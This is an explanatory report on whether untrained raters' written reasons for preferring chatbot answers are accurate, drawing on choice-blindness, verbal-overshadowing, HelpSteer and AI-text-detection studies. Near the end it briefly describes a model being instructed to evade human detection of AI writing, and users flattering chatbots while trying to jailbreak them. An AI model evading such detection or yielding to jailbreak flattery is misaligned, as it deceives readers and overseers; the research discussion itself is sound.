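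They also expected people to identify their reasons accurately when their profession teaches explicit rules. In the research they reviewed, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists had at least some idea of how they weighted the evidence, probably because they had been taught how. An annotator with written guidelines is in a similar position, but an untrained rater has only everyday notions of what makes writing good.

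### Choice blindness

Experiments like the one with stockings can show that some people in a group are wrong about their reasons, but not which people. Nisbett and Wilson also had students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to name Tide when later asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs, and gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide". But if 20 students in 100 say Tide and 10 would have said it anyway, half of those reasons could be true, and nobody can tell which half.

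Johansson, Hall and colleagues remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme had continued its work. Their own method addresses the problem of individual cases. In their *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), people chose the more attractive face from each pair of photographs. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on a few trials used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

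Participants objected at the time on only 13% of these trials. On the rest, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, these explanations did not differ from explanations of genuine choices in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. If someone says they chose a woman for her earrings, but only the woman they rejected was wearing any, the earrings were not the reason for their choice.

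### Raters who explained the answer they had rejected

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on 50 people comparing chatbot answers. The raters came from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. They had to be fluent in English and have a good record on earlier tasks, but they needed no subject knowledge or training in judging text, so they are similar to the untrained raters this report covers.

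Each rater saw 20 pairs of short answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for preference training, and picked the better answer in each pair. On half the trials, a new page then showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the rater to explain the choice. On four of these trials, the page showed the answer the rater had rejected. The other answer was no longer visible, and the page didn't show which answer had been A and which B.

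Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9.0%). Those objections came from 11 people, while the other 39 let all four of their swaps pass. Wu gives a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share of swaps that went undetected. This is probably too narrow, because it treats the 200 swaps as independent when each person contributed four. The share of people who objected at least once was 22%, with an interval of roughly 13% to 35%.

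Wu then sorted the 200 explanations by which answer they described:

| What the explanation described | Number | Share | Example from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The original choice | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| The swapped answer | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
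| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 explanations that described the swapped answer are the clearest evidence of confabulation, because the raters justified their choices with something found only in the answers they had rejected. Some of these comments accurately described the text on the screen. The answer praised for its "clear list of steps" did contain a list of steps, but the original choice did not, so the list could not have been the reason for that choice.

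Others were wrong in both respects. One rater had chosen an answer linking Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The rater praised it as "specific and accurate", although Wu notes that it contained factual errors. The page presented this answer as the better one, and the rater seems to have accepted that and looked for something to praise.

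The 69 explanations that described the original choice suggest the opposite. These raters didn't object to the swap, but they wrote about the answer they had actually chosen, so they must have remembered something of it. The features they mentioned belonged to that answer, though this doesn't prove that those features had decided the choice. Of the 182 explanations that did not mention the swap, 38% described the original choice and 23% described the swapped answer.

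The remaining 71 explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", fit almost any answer. They don't show whether the rater was fooled, but they do show how little some untrained raters write when asked for a reason, even on a site that checked each response for length and variety of vocabulary.

The finding that 91% of swaps went undetected is not an error rate for ordinary feedback, because no developer swaps raters' choices on purpose. Only 21% of the explanations demonstrably justified the wrong answer. Most annotation tools also keep both answers in view, which would have made the swaps much easier to notice. However, the 21% figure might underestimate how often raters make up reasons, since they can also do so for a genuine choice, which no swap would expose. Explanations of undetected swaps were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write, so a developer could not filter them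 out by length or writing time.

Language models first sorted the explanations into categories, using both answers and the explanation, and a person checked their work. A second round of review moved 13 of the 200 explanations to a different category. The proportions in the table are therefore rough estimates, and they come from only 50 raters and one dataset.

### Noticing and saying nothing

People who say nothing may still have noticed that something was wrong. Petter Johansson, who led the 2005 experiment, told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed something odd but were afraid to say so.

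Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the point more directly. In their first experiment, 41 people at a German university chose between colour photographs on a computer that swapped eight of their choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to identify the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30. They identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not clearly objected to, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they said nothing about.

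The result was weaker when the photographs were black-and-white and showed unfamiliar faces, like those in the original research. The 23 participants in this experiment later identified 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported. Faces are hard to remember, so the test may have missed some swaps that people noticed at the time. Across both experiments, the researchers estimate that participants had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report.

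Some people said they kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had made an error. Of the ten who never objected to any swap in the first experiment, nine assumed that the swaps were part of the task, and eight admitted giving reasons for the picture in front of them.

Wu's raters may have behaved similarly. Nine of those who had let every swap pass described the trick in a questionnaire at the end, and 40% of all the raters showed some awareness of it. Wu argues that whether a rater noticed hardly matters to a developer, who receives the same wrong record either way. This is true for the label, but noticing matters a great deal to the question of self-knowledge, because a person who notices the swap and plays along still knows their own preference.

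Eight people in Grassi and colleagues' experiment played along, knowingly giving reasons for choices they had not made, because they were asked to explain them. Unlike confabulation, this is insincere, but the resulting comments are no more useful as feedback. A paid rater who must fill in an explanation box before moving on has the same incentive to write something plausible.

The strength of the preference probably also matters. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to object when they had been confident in their choice, and some said the two pictures had been much the same to them. Grassi and colleagues cite research in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confabulation to decisions based on weak evidence, and notes that people have reasonable access to their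 reasons in other circumstances.

Wu's raters may often have had weak preferences. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. They were comparing short answers to other people's questions. A user who needs the answer has more at stake and might be harder to fool, though Wu did not test this.

### Does explaining a judgement change it?

Several experiments suggest that giving a reason for a judgement can also change the judgement. Wu cites research in which people who had accepted a swapped face as their own choice preferred that face in later choices, and in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. Grassi and colleagues suspect that some of these people had no firm view to begin with and simply changed their minds.

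In 1991, Timothy Wilson, who co-wrote the stockings study, and Jonathan Schooler tested how giving reasons affects people's judgements. *The Introspection Trap* (2026), a blog post from Claude's Cafe, recounts the design. Two groups tasted and ranked several strawberry jams, and one of them wrote down the reasons for their preferences before ranking. Wilson and Schooler then compared both groups' rankings with those of a panel of food experts. The group that gave no reasons agreed closely with the experts, and the group that gave reasons agreed less.

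Nisbett and Wilson's theory suggests why. If people find reasons by asking what would plausibly make a jam good, they will think of qualities that are easy to put into words, such as lumps or sweetness, and may then rank the jams by those. They would leave out the qualities that had shaped their enjoyment because those are hard to name.

Expert opinion is a debatable standard for jam. Someone who likes it sweeter than the experts do isn't making a mistake, and a developer who wants to know what ordinary users enjoy might not care what a panel thinks. The result is worrying mainly because the two groups differed only in whether they wrote down their reasons. If writing reasons changed people's rankings, then asking for reasons altered what the developer was trying to measure.

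### Describing a face and then recognising it

A year earlier, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler had found a related effect in memory. Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022) summarise the experiment in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*. Young adults watched a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then wrote a detailed description of the robber, while others did an unrelated verbal task. Finally, everyone tried to pick him out of a line-up of eight faces that all fitted his description. Those who had described him succeeded less often, an effect the researchers called verbal overshadowing.

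Later studies did not always find the effect, and a pooled analysis found it to be smaller than first reported. In 2014, a large group of laboratories therefore repeated two of the original experiments, with a plan registered in advance. People who described the robber 20 minutes after the video, just before the line-up, identified him significantly less often than people who had not described him. The effect was much smaller when people described him immediately after the video and then waited 20 minutes before the line-up.

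Researchers still disagree about what the description does. Picking the robber less often could mean that people remember him less well, or only that they are more reluctant to pick anyone. To separate the two, a later team included line-ups without the robber. They found that describing him after a delay made people worse at telling the guilty from the innocent, but describing him at once did not. The delayed descriptions also contained more features shared by everyone in the line-up and fewer that set the robber apart, so relying on them would not have helped.

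Holdstock and colleagues then ran the delayed version with 1,000 young and 1,000 older adults. As before, describing the criminal reduced correct identifications in both age groups, but this time it appeared to make participants more cautious rather than worse at telling the faces apart.

Describing a face can also help people recognise it later. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people saw a series of faces and, as soon as each one disappeared, either described it or counted backwards. They later recognised the described faces better. Writing a description straight away seems to make people take in more of what they have just seen.

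Results for wine are also mixed. Earlier researchers sometimes found that describing a wine made it harder to recognise, but not consistently. Jarrett (2009), in *Practising describing wines could help you become a connoisseur*, reports an attempt to reproduce the effect with 20 novices and 20 regular drinkers who had no formal training. Each person tasted a red wine, waited four minutes and then tried to pick it out from four wines. Half described the wine during the wait, and half did a crossword. The describers did better, whether they were novices or regular drinkers. Jarrett adds that crosswords can interfere with recognising faces, so the describers may have done better partly because the crossword distracted the others.

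Verbal overshadowing affects memory, which a rater hardly needs with both answers on the screen. It is a greater concern when someone comments on a long conversation after it has ended, or on an answer they can no longer see. The jam result is more relevant to ordinary annotation because it involved a change in preference, and giving reasons can change a rater's preference even with the text in full view.

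### What a stated reason is worth

A person's preference and their explanation for it may not be equally reliable, so a developer who collects both should not assume that they are. Someone can reliably prefer better answers without being able to say why. The passers-by, for example, might have reliably chosen better stockings if the pairs had differed in quality. In such cases the preference label is informative, but the explanation is only plausible. Training methods that reward a judge for giving the same reasons as the annotator put the most weight on the explanation, which may be the part of the feedback that the annotator knows least about.

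A judge can also learn the mistaken reasons that raters share. If raters prefer an answer for its confident tone but believe people ought to value accuracy, many will write "more accurate", and a judge will learn to label confident answers "more accurate".

The order of the task also matters. If raters have to explain before they choose, the label may come to reflect whatever was easiest to say about the two answers. Choosing first protects the label from its own explanation, but over a long session earlier explanations may still affect later choices. A rater who has just justified ten choices by the answers' structure may start looking for structure in the eleventh pair. None of these experiments measured that effect in people rating chatbot answers.

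Most of these worries disappear when the comment names a fault that anyone can check. If a rater writes "the second date is wrong", and it is, the developer can correct the date whatever the real reason for the rater's choice. The rater might already have disliked the answer's tone and found the wrong date only while looking for something to complain about, but the comment is still true and useful. Asking for a reason may even have improved the feedback in this case, by making the rater read the answer more closely.

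People are also most likely to report their reasons correctly when those reasons are checkable faults. If a program crashes, the crash is a noticeable and plausible cause of a low rating, and there are few other plausible causes. Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people to be right under these conditions.

Many complaints fall in between. In the treaty example, anyone can see that the answer called "too wordy" is long, but not whether the reader disliked it for its length or because they had half noticed the wrong year. The developer could find out by showing the same reader a shorter answer with the same wrong year, and an answer of the original length with the right year.

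## How accurate are raters' comments on text written by models?

Few researchers have checked on a large scale whether raters' comments on chatbot answers are true, which requires comparing each comment with the answer. The largest collections of comments mostly include measures of how well the raters agreed. Smaller studies come closer to measuring accuracy, because the researchers knew who had written the text or had checked it for errors themselves. In these studies, people without relevant experience missed most factual errors and often blamed the wrong feature of a text.

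### How HelpSteer3 collected its comments

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company NVIDIA collected comments on about 82,000 language model responses. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries took part. Three to five of them commented on each response, each writing two to ten sentences about how helpful it was. They saw two responses to the same prompt and could revise both comments before submitting them. They could look up facts online but were not allowed to use a language model.

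Every comment had to begin "The response is ... helpful", with the gap filled by "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly". Each comment therefore contained a score on a five-step scale, and these scores were easy to compare automatically across annotators. The reasons that followed would have been much harder to compare.

Many of these annotators were specialists rather than untrained raters. Those who commented on science needed a relevant qualification, such as a degree in the field, and those who commented on code needed either a relevant qualification or experience in software engineering. These two groups and the annotators who judged responses in other languages supplied more than half of the data. The remaining annotators, who commented on general questions, were closer to ordinary users, but a data company recruited and managed them.

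Coding comments were the longest, averaging 519 characters, compared with 438 for the whole dataset. The researchers suggest that annotators who check code find concrete problems to describe.

In a companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators who met similar entry requirements explained each preference in 10 to 50 words. Later researchers used these explanations to train judges.

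### Outliers that "tend to be mistaken"

HelpSteer3 concluded from a reading of some early comments that outliers "tend to be mistaken", such as an annotator who calls a response slightly helpful when four others call it perfectly helpful. It therefore kept only the three comments on each response that agreed most closely about its helpfulness. If even these three were far apart, it dropped the response, because someone had usually overlooked or misunderstood something important.

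This is direct evidence about accuracy, since people compared comments with responses, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many outliers they checked or how many were wrong. An outlying comment may also come from the only annotator who noticed a real fault. In the OpenAI study of misleading summaries, experienced contractors working alone found the planted fault 27% of the time. Suppose five annotators each have a 27% chance of finding a fault, independently, and lower their score if they do. At least one will find it 79% of the time, but three or more will find it only 13% of the time. When fewer than three find it, the three most similar comments will come from people who missed it.

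Those faults were deliberately hard to spot, so the loss would be smaller for obvious ones. The rule also removes annotators who complain about faults that don't exist. Whether it makes the comments more accurate overall depends on which kind of outlier is more common, which probably varies with the task's difficulty.

The annotators who wrote the three remaining comments agree on how helpful the response is, but they may disagree about what is wrong with it. One might call an answer "mostly helpful" because a date is wrong, another because it lacks an example, and a third because it is too long. The filter would keep all three comments. The researchers see this variety as an advantage because different people may notice different problems, but the filter doesn't check whether the problems they describe are real.

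### Agreement before and after filtering

An earlier NVIDIA dataset shows how much agreement can rise between the first annotations and the published ones. For Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, about 1,000 annotators in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. They were not expected to know how to program, so the researchers removed prompts that contained code. Agreement is given as a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

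| Quality scored | First annotations | After improvements | After the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Several changes contributed to the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 for helpfulness. The researchers clarified their guidelines, for example on how to score an answer to an unclear request. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and the data company removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. The researchers kept only the three most similar annotations of each response, then removed responses on which the annotators' helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. Altogether, the filtering removed about half of all annotations.

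In the follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses. Filtering alone raised kappa from 0.489 for the raw preferences to 0.843. The researchers kept the three most similar preferences for each pair and removed pairs on which these still differed widely.

Filtering of this kind can produce agreement even when the answers are random. Suppose five raters answer a yes-or-no question by flipping coins. At least three coins must land the same way, so a developer who keeps the three most similar answers will see perfect agreement. Kappa rises from 0 to 1, although the answers contain no information. The agreement figure from before filtering is therefore the better guide to how far to trust the next comment.

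The NVIDIA annotators' scores were clearly not random, and the filtered scores were useful. The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter model as a judge on several datasets. It reached 88.8% on a benchmark of preferences when trained on HelpSteer2, but only 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, for which a single annotator had scored each response. The two datasets also differ in other ways, such as the quality of the responses, so the extra annotators and filtering may explain only part of the gain.

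Agreement between raters, as measured by kappa, can be low even when they are careful. When nearly every response gets the same high score, raters often agree by chance, so a few disagreements are enough to make kappa low. The average coherence score, for example, was 3.64 out of 4.

### Do the comments help a model improve its answers?

The HelpSteer3 researchers also tested whether their annotators' comments were useful. They trained one model to write similar comments and another to edit responses based on them. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests with answers judged by a language model, this process raised one model's score from 62.4 to 74.8 and a stronger model's from 85.0 to 87.0. With many drafts and comments for each request, the score reached 92.7, slightly above the scores of the leading reasoning models they compared it with in March 2025.

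Some of this improvement would have happened without comments. The researchers trained another editor on the same edits but never gave it the comments. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 86.4 for an equivalent editor that was given them. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could be partly luck. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of easier requests, the editor without comments scored higher, 67.4 against 64.4. The researchers conclude that comments help with difficult tasks, where an editor needs guidance on what to fix, but not with simple ones.

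In-house annotators also compared the stronger model's original answers with its edited ones on 44 prompts. They preferred the edited answer 16 times and the original 7 times, with 21 ties. If neither version were better, a split at least this uneven would happen about 9% of the time.

Many of the trained commenter's comments described a response without suggesting any way to improve it. The researchers estimated that only about two in ten gave the editor something it could use. To find more of these, they generated up to 64 comments on a response and ranked them by how many words such as "however", "lack" and "improve" they contained. The commenter had learned to imitate the annotators, so many of the annotators' comments probably also described responses without suggesting improvements.

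Early in the project, the people who edited responses for the dataset often changed what they thought needed changing instead of following the comments. Wang and colleagues treated these as bad edits and had the tasks redone. Some editors may have preferred an easier change, since the bad edits tended to shorten the text. Others may have ignored a comment because they thought it was wrong. The dataset doesn't distinguish between these two reasons.

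### The reasons that raters write down

HelpSteer2-Preference makes it possible to count the reasons people give for preferring one response. Annotators typically wrote about four sentences for each choice. A language model then read 6,618 of these explanations and answered yes-or-no questions about what each one discussed:

| Topic | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness or understanding | 77.5% |
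| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Length | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |
| Style | 5.9% |

"Style" here means tone, such as whether a response was friendly, funny or persuasive. Only 0.3% of explanations discussed how authoritative or assertive a response was. The researchers counted other aspects of presentation separately. How well a response was written came up in 38.0% of explanations, and its structure came up in 13.5%.

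Wang and colleagues compare the 5.9% with earlier research in which style substantially influenced people's judgements. They take the low figure as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance worked. The guidelines told annotators to prioritise instruction-following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Annotators could still give style as a reason, and one of the sample explanations in the guidelines uses "style and formatting" to justify a slight preference.

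The same figure could also have arisen if annotators who knew that correctness ranks above presentation wrote "more correct" even when a confident tone had swayed them. They had just scored both responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so those words were fresh in their minds. If people explain their choices with whatever reason seems plausible, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed, guidelines like these give them a list of reasons to use. The guidance may have changed the choices, the explanations or both, and counting the explanations can't show which.

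To find out whether style affects annotators' choices, researchers would have to vary the style of a response while keeping its content the same. The order of the responses may also affect choices, though annotators would be unlikely to write this down. In the dataset, they preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that the response seen last may make a stronger impression, although stronger models may also have written more of the second responses.

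Training a judge on the annotators' explanations did not improve it. A model trained only to predict which response annotators preferred scored 90.0% on a benchmark, while one trained to write their full explanations as well scored 88.1%. The explanations may still have been accurate, because imitating free-form text is a difficult way to learn and there were fewer than 7,000 pairs. The result is consistent with the later finding that imitating human critiques made one small judge slightly worse.

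### Confident answers hide factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) did vary the style of responses. Five language models wrote product descriptions, summaries of news articles and answers to "how to" questions, with hidden instructions to sound cautious, sound authoritative, use simple words or use technical ones. Native English speakers from Prolific, the website that Wu also used, then ticked boxes for the kinds of error they found in each response. These raters had good records on earlier tasks but no particular expertise, and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia.

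The researchers carefully checked a sample of the responses themselves. Leaving out responses in which the model refused to answer, the two groups found factual errors at very different rates:

| Style of response | Crowd workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
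| Technical words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Even if every response the crowd workers flagged did contain an error, they caught at most about a tenth of the authoritative responses with errors and at most a little over half of the cautious ones with errors. An authoritative tone apparently made people less likely to notice errors, whereas technical language made little difference to how many they reported.

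The researchers' own figures are rough because they appear to come from only about 50 to 60 responses in each style. The 95% interval for the 24.6% figure runs from about 15% to 37%. It is therefore unclear whether authoritative responses contained more errors than cautious ones, but crowd workers clearly reported too few errors. The researchers also acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

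The way the researchers combined the crowd workers' answers may have hidden some of the errors the workers found. In the first part of the study, the researchers collected four judgements of each response and used the most common one. If they did the same here, one rater who found an error would have been outvoted by three who didn't, just as an outlier's comment would be dropped from HelpSteer3.

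In the first part, raters agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a measure similar to kappa, which the researchers call good agreement. But raters can also agree because they all missed an error, and the second part suggests that this often happened.

These raters ticked boxes to mark whether a named kind of error was present. That is easier than writing a comment, because a person writing freely first has to think of checking the facts. Free comments would probably mention even fewer of these errors, although Hosking and colleagues did not test that.

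### Noticing a bad answer but naming the wrong fault

The same study included an attention check that also turned out to test whether raters could diagnose a problem. Some responses had been written for a different prompt. For example, a rater who expected a recipe might see a product description. Raters scored the mismatched response below the other one more than 97% of the time, so they almost always detected that something was wrong.

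Raters correctly marked responses paired with the wrong request as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions than the properly matched responses. Pairing a response with the wrong request doesn't change whether its statements are true, and the form told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters formed a bad first impression and then assumed the response had other faults, which resembles a reverse halo effect.

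If these raters had written comments, many would presumably have said, correctly, that the response was off topic. Some would also have called it inaccurate, although the mismatch had no bearing on accuracy. A developer who counted complaints about accuracy would then find many about irrelevant responses and few about confident responses that were wrong.

Raters' overall scores didn't make up for the missed errors. A separate group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. More assertive responses also received higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers can't tell whether the assertive tone raised the scores or better responses sounded more assertive.

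The large difference between this correlation and the 0.3% of HelpSteer2-Preference explanations that mention assertiveness does not measure the gap between what sways people and what they admit to. The crowd workers scored responses by their own standards, while NVIDIA's annotators followed detailed guidelines that ranked correctness above presentation, which may have reduced the influence of tone. The comparison shows only that tone can affect people's judgements a great deal, and that explanations which never mention tone are not evidence that it had no effect.

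### Who wrote this article?

Detecting text written by AI is a useful test of raters because the right answer is known. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected articles from American publications such as *The New York Times*. For each one, they had a language model write an article with the same title and a similar length. Freelancers read the articles in random order, decided whether a person or an AI had written each one, and explained their decision in a paragraph. Nobody trained them or told them which answers were right.

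In the first experiment, nine people judged the same 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four either never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. The other five often used them for writing or editing.

| | Rarely or never used AI for writing | Often used AI for writing |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles correctly identified | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | about 52% | 3% to 4% |
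| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.39 |

After the correction for guessing used earlier for wines and faces, k is about 0.05 for the inexperienced raters and 0.89 for the frequent users. The inexperienced raters were nearly as confident as the frequent users, so a developer could not have identified the good judgements by asking raters how sure they were.

The written explanations show where the inexperienced raters went wrong. They took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users knew which words AI models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced raters also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but the human articles contained more grammatical errors. They attributed neutral writing to AI too, so they misjudged many of the human articles.

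These mistakes differ from those in the earlier studies of error marking. A rater who writes "the tone is neutral, so an AI wrote this" may be right about the tone but wrong to believe that neutral writing comes from AI, and checking the description against the article would not reveal that mistake. Similarly, a user might praise a chatbot's answer because it "gives exact figures", which it does, even though the figures are invented.

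The percentages are imprecise because the inexperienced group had only four people. Russell and colleagues summarise that group's wrong cues but don't report how often each one appeared. However, they note that research from before ChatGPT also found that most people couldn't reliably detect AI text, though a few did very well.

### What the frequent users noticed

The five frequent users then judged 240 more articles, some of them written by other models or paraphrased to avoid detection. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. Like Gawel's wine tasters, these people had no training in the task but a lot of relevant experience. Several were recruited because their backgrounds resembled that of a very successful rater in an early trial, so they don't represent chatbot users in general.

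The raters' explanations often had little in common. Even vocabulary, the most frequent topic, appeared in only 53.1% of them. One rater paid most attention to how articles flowed, and another to whether quotations sounded natural. Only one noticed that the AI articles kept using the same names, although 63.3% of those by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet included someone named Emily or Sarah. As with the coffee descriptions, keeping only the comments that several raters agreed on would have discarded this observation.

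A reason that helps a rater recognize one model's writing can mislead the rater about another's. One frequent user identified at least 86.7% of the AI articles in each of the first three experiments, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. This rater had come to treat informal language, such as contractions and slang, as a sign of human writing, and o1-pro used plenty of both. When o1-pro was also told to hide its origins, the rater missed every AI article.

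To create those disguised articles, the researchers paid the raters to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guide to AI writing, and gave it to o1-pro with instructions to avoid everything in it. The majority verdict was still right on all 60 articles. Perhaps o1-pro didn't follow the guide completely, as the raters did find some familiar clues. The raters may also have relied partly on clues they had not written down. Their confidence fell, which suggests that the listed clues had mattered.

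The guide was less useful to language models used as detectors. It raised the share of AI articles that GPT-4o identified from 71.3% to 76.0%, but also raised the share of human articles it mislabeled as AI from 6.7% to 8.7%. With the guide, OpenAI's o1 identified fewer AI articles in three of the five experiments and no more in the other two, although it stopped mislabeling human articles. Neither model came close to the accuracy of the people who had supplied the clues, so in this case excellent judges could not pass on their skill just by writing down their reasons. These models are now old, and a current one might make better use of the guide.

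### Ratings without a settled preference

Most of this evidence concerns whether raters describe a text correctly. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater may have no settled opinion to explain in the first place. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no real view on, often to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

The paper looks for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. One person gave the same offer of help, in reply to "Hello", scores of 10, 50 and 100. Among 683 pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same person, 136 (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers also examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and response were exactly the same. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them and had formed one on the spot in 14. Because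 these cases were chosen for being inconsistent, the proportions don't mean that most ratings reflect no real preference.

Wording also affected ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing. Among pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

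Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency did not just add random noise that would cancel out. The paper found no personal characteristics, such as age or political views, that predicted which raters would be inconsistent.

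The changed verdicts are not necessarily better. A rater who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so selecting for consistency may partly select raters who are strict about everything. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They also accept that many ordinary comparisons, in which one response is clearly better, probably reflect stable preferences.

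Comments from a rater with no settled preference can still be accurate. The person who rated the greeting three times could have called it "friendly" when giving it 100 and "generic" when giving it 10, and both descriptions would have been fair. A developer who trained a judge on those comments would teach it two accurate descriptions of the same reply, one paired with a high score and the other with a low score.

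## Can complaints from ordinary users improve a model?

Chatbot users often comment on answers without being asked. Someone who types "no, I meant the other treaty" is giving written feedback, even if they only want a better answer. Companies that run chatbots hold enormous numbers of these messages. Public collections of these messages do not record what the users know, but many users are presumably untrained raters. Unlike a paid rater, though, a user knows what they wanted when they asked. Researchers disagree about whether the content of these messages helps improve a model.

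### Finding feedback in conversations

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined the first 300 conversations of more than one turn in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. After setting aside those that were offensive or not in English, they found feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. They sorted the 101 pieces of feedback into five types, illustrated here by a user who has asked when a treaty was signed:

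| Type | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "I'm asking for the year of signing" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, it was 1921" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

Complaints (the first four types combined) outnumbered praise by ten to one. Users have more reason to complain than to say thank you, because a complaint may get them a better answer next.

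The researchers then had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, extract feedback automatically. From the conversations they had already read, it extracted 134 passages, of which 58 matched feedback the human reader had marked, a precision of 43%. The model found about 58% of the marked cases. Only 38 of the matches also had the right type. Some of the mismatches were debatable. For example, after a chatbot explained how it worked, one user asked whether they could make it on their own computer. The model labeled this a request for clarification, while the human reader labeled it a new question.

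Later attempts to detect feedback with language models also made many errors. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, then gave GPT-4o-mini more detailed instructions with examples. The model found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's labels with those of expert annotators. Agreement (kappa) was 0.69 for signs of satisfaction but only 0.50 for signs of dissatisfaction, about as high as it was between people.

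If a program that extracts user feedback mistakes a new question for a complaint, training may treat a good answer as a bad one. Some of the noise in experiments on user feedback therefore comes from extraction errors rather than from the users. Newer models probably extract feedback more accurately.

The first training results came in 2024, when Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,400 answers that users had apparently praised. GPT-4 rated its answers above the original model's 78% of the time. Adding answers that users had complained about, as examples to avoid, raised the figure to 79%. But almost any chat data would have helped, because the original model had not been trained to hold a conversation. Training on the same number of randomly chosen chats gave 75%, so the feedback itself added only a few percentage points.

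### What users praise

Liu and colleagues looked at the requests that came before praise in LMSYS-Chat-1M and in WildChat, whose users received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. In both datasets, these requests scored slightly higher for toxicity than randomly chosen ones. After reading some of them, the researchers found that users who made inappropriate requests tended to praise the model for not refusing.

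In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the requests that led to praise were worse written. They averaged 0.18 on a score for qualities such as specificity, compared with 0.31 for random requests. Many came from people who praised the model to encourage it while trying to "jailbreak" it, or get it to break its safety rules. In WildChat, by contrast, praised requests scored slightly above average (0.33 against 0.31). Many people in the LMSYS collection were there to test chatbots, so their praise is a poor guide to how people with practical tasks give praise.

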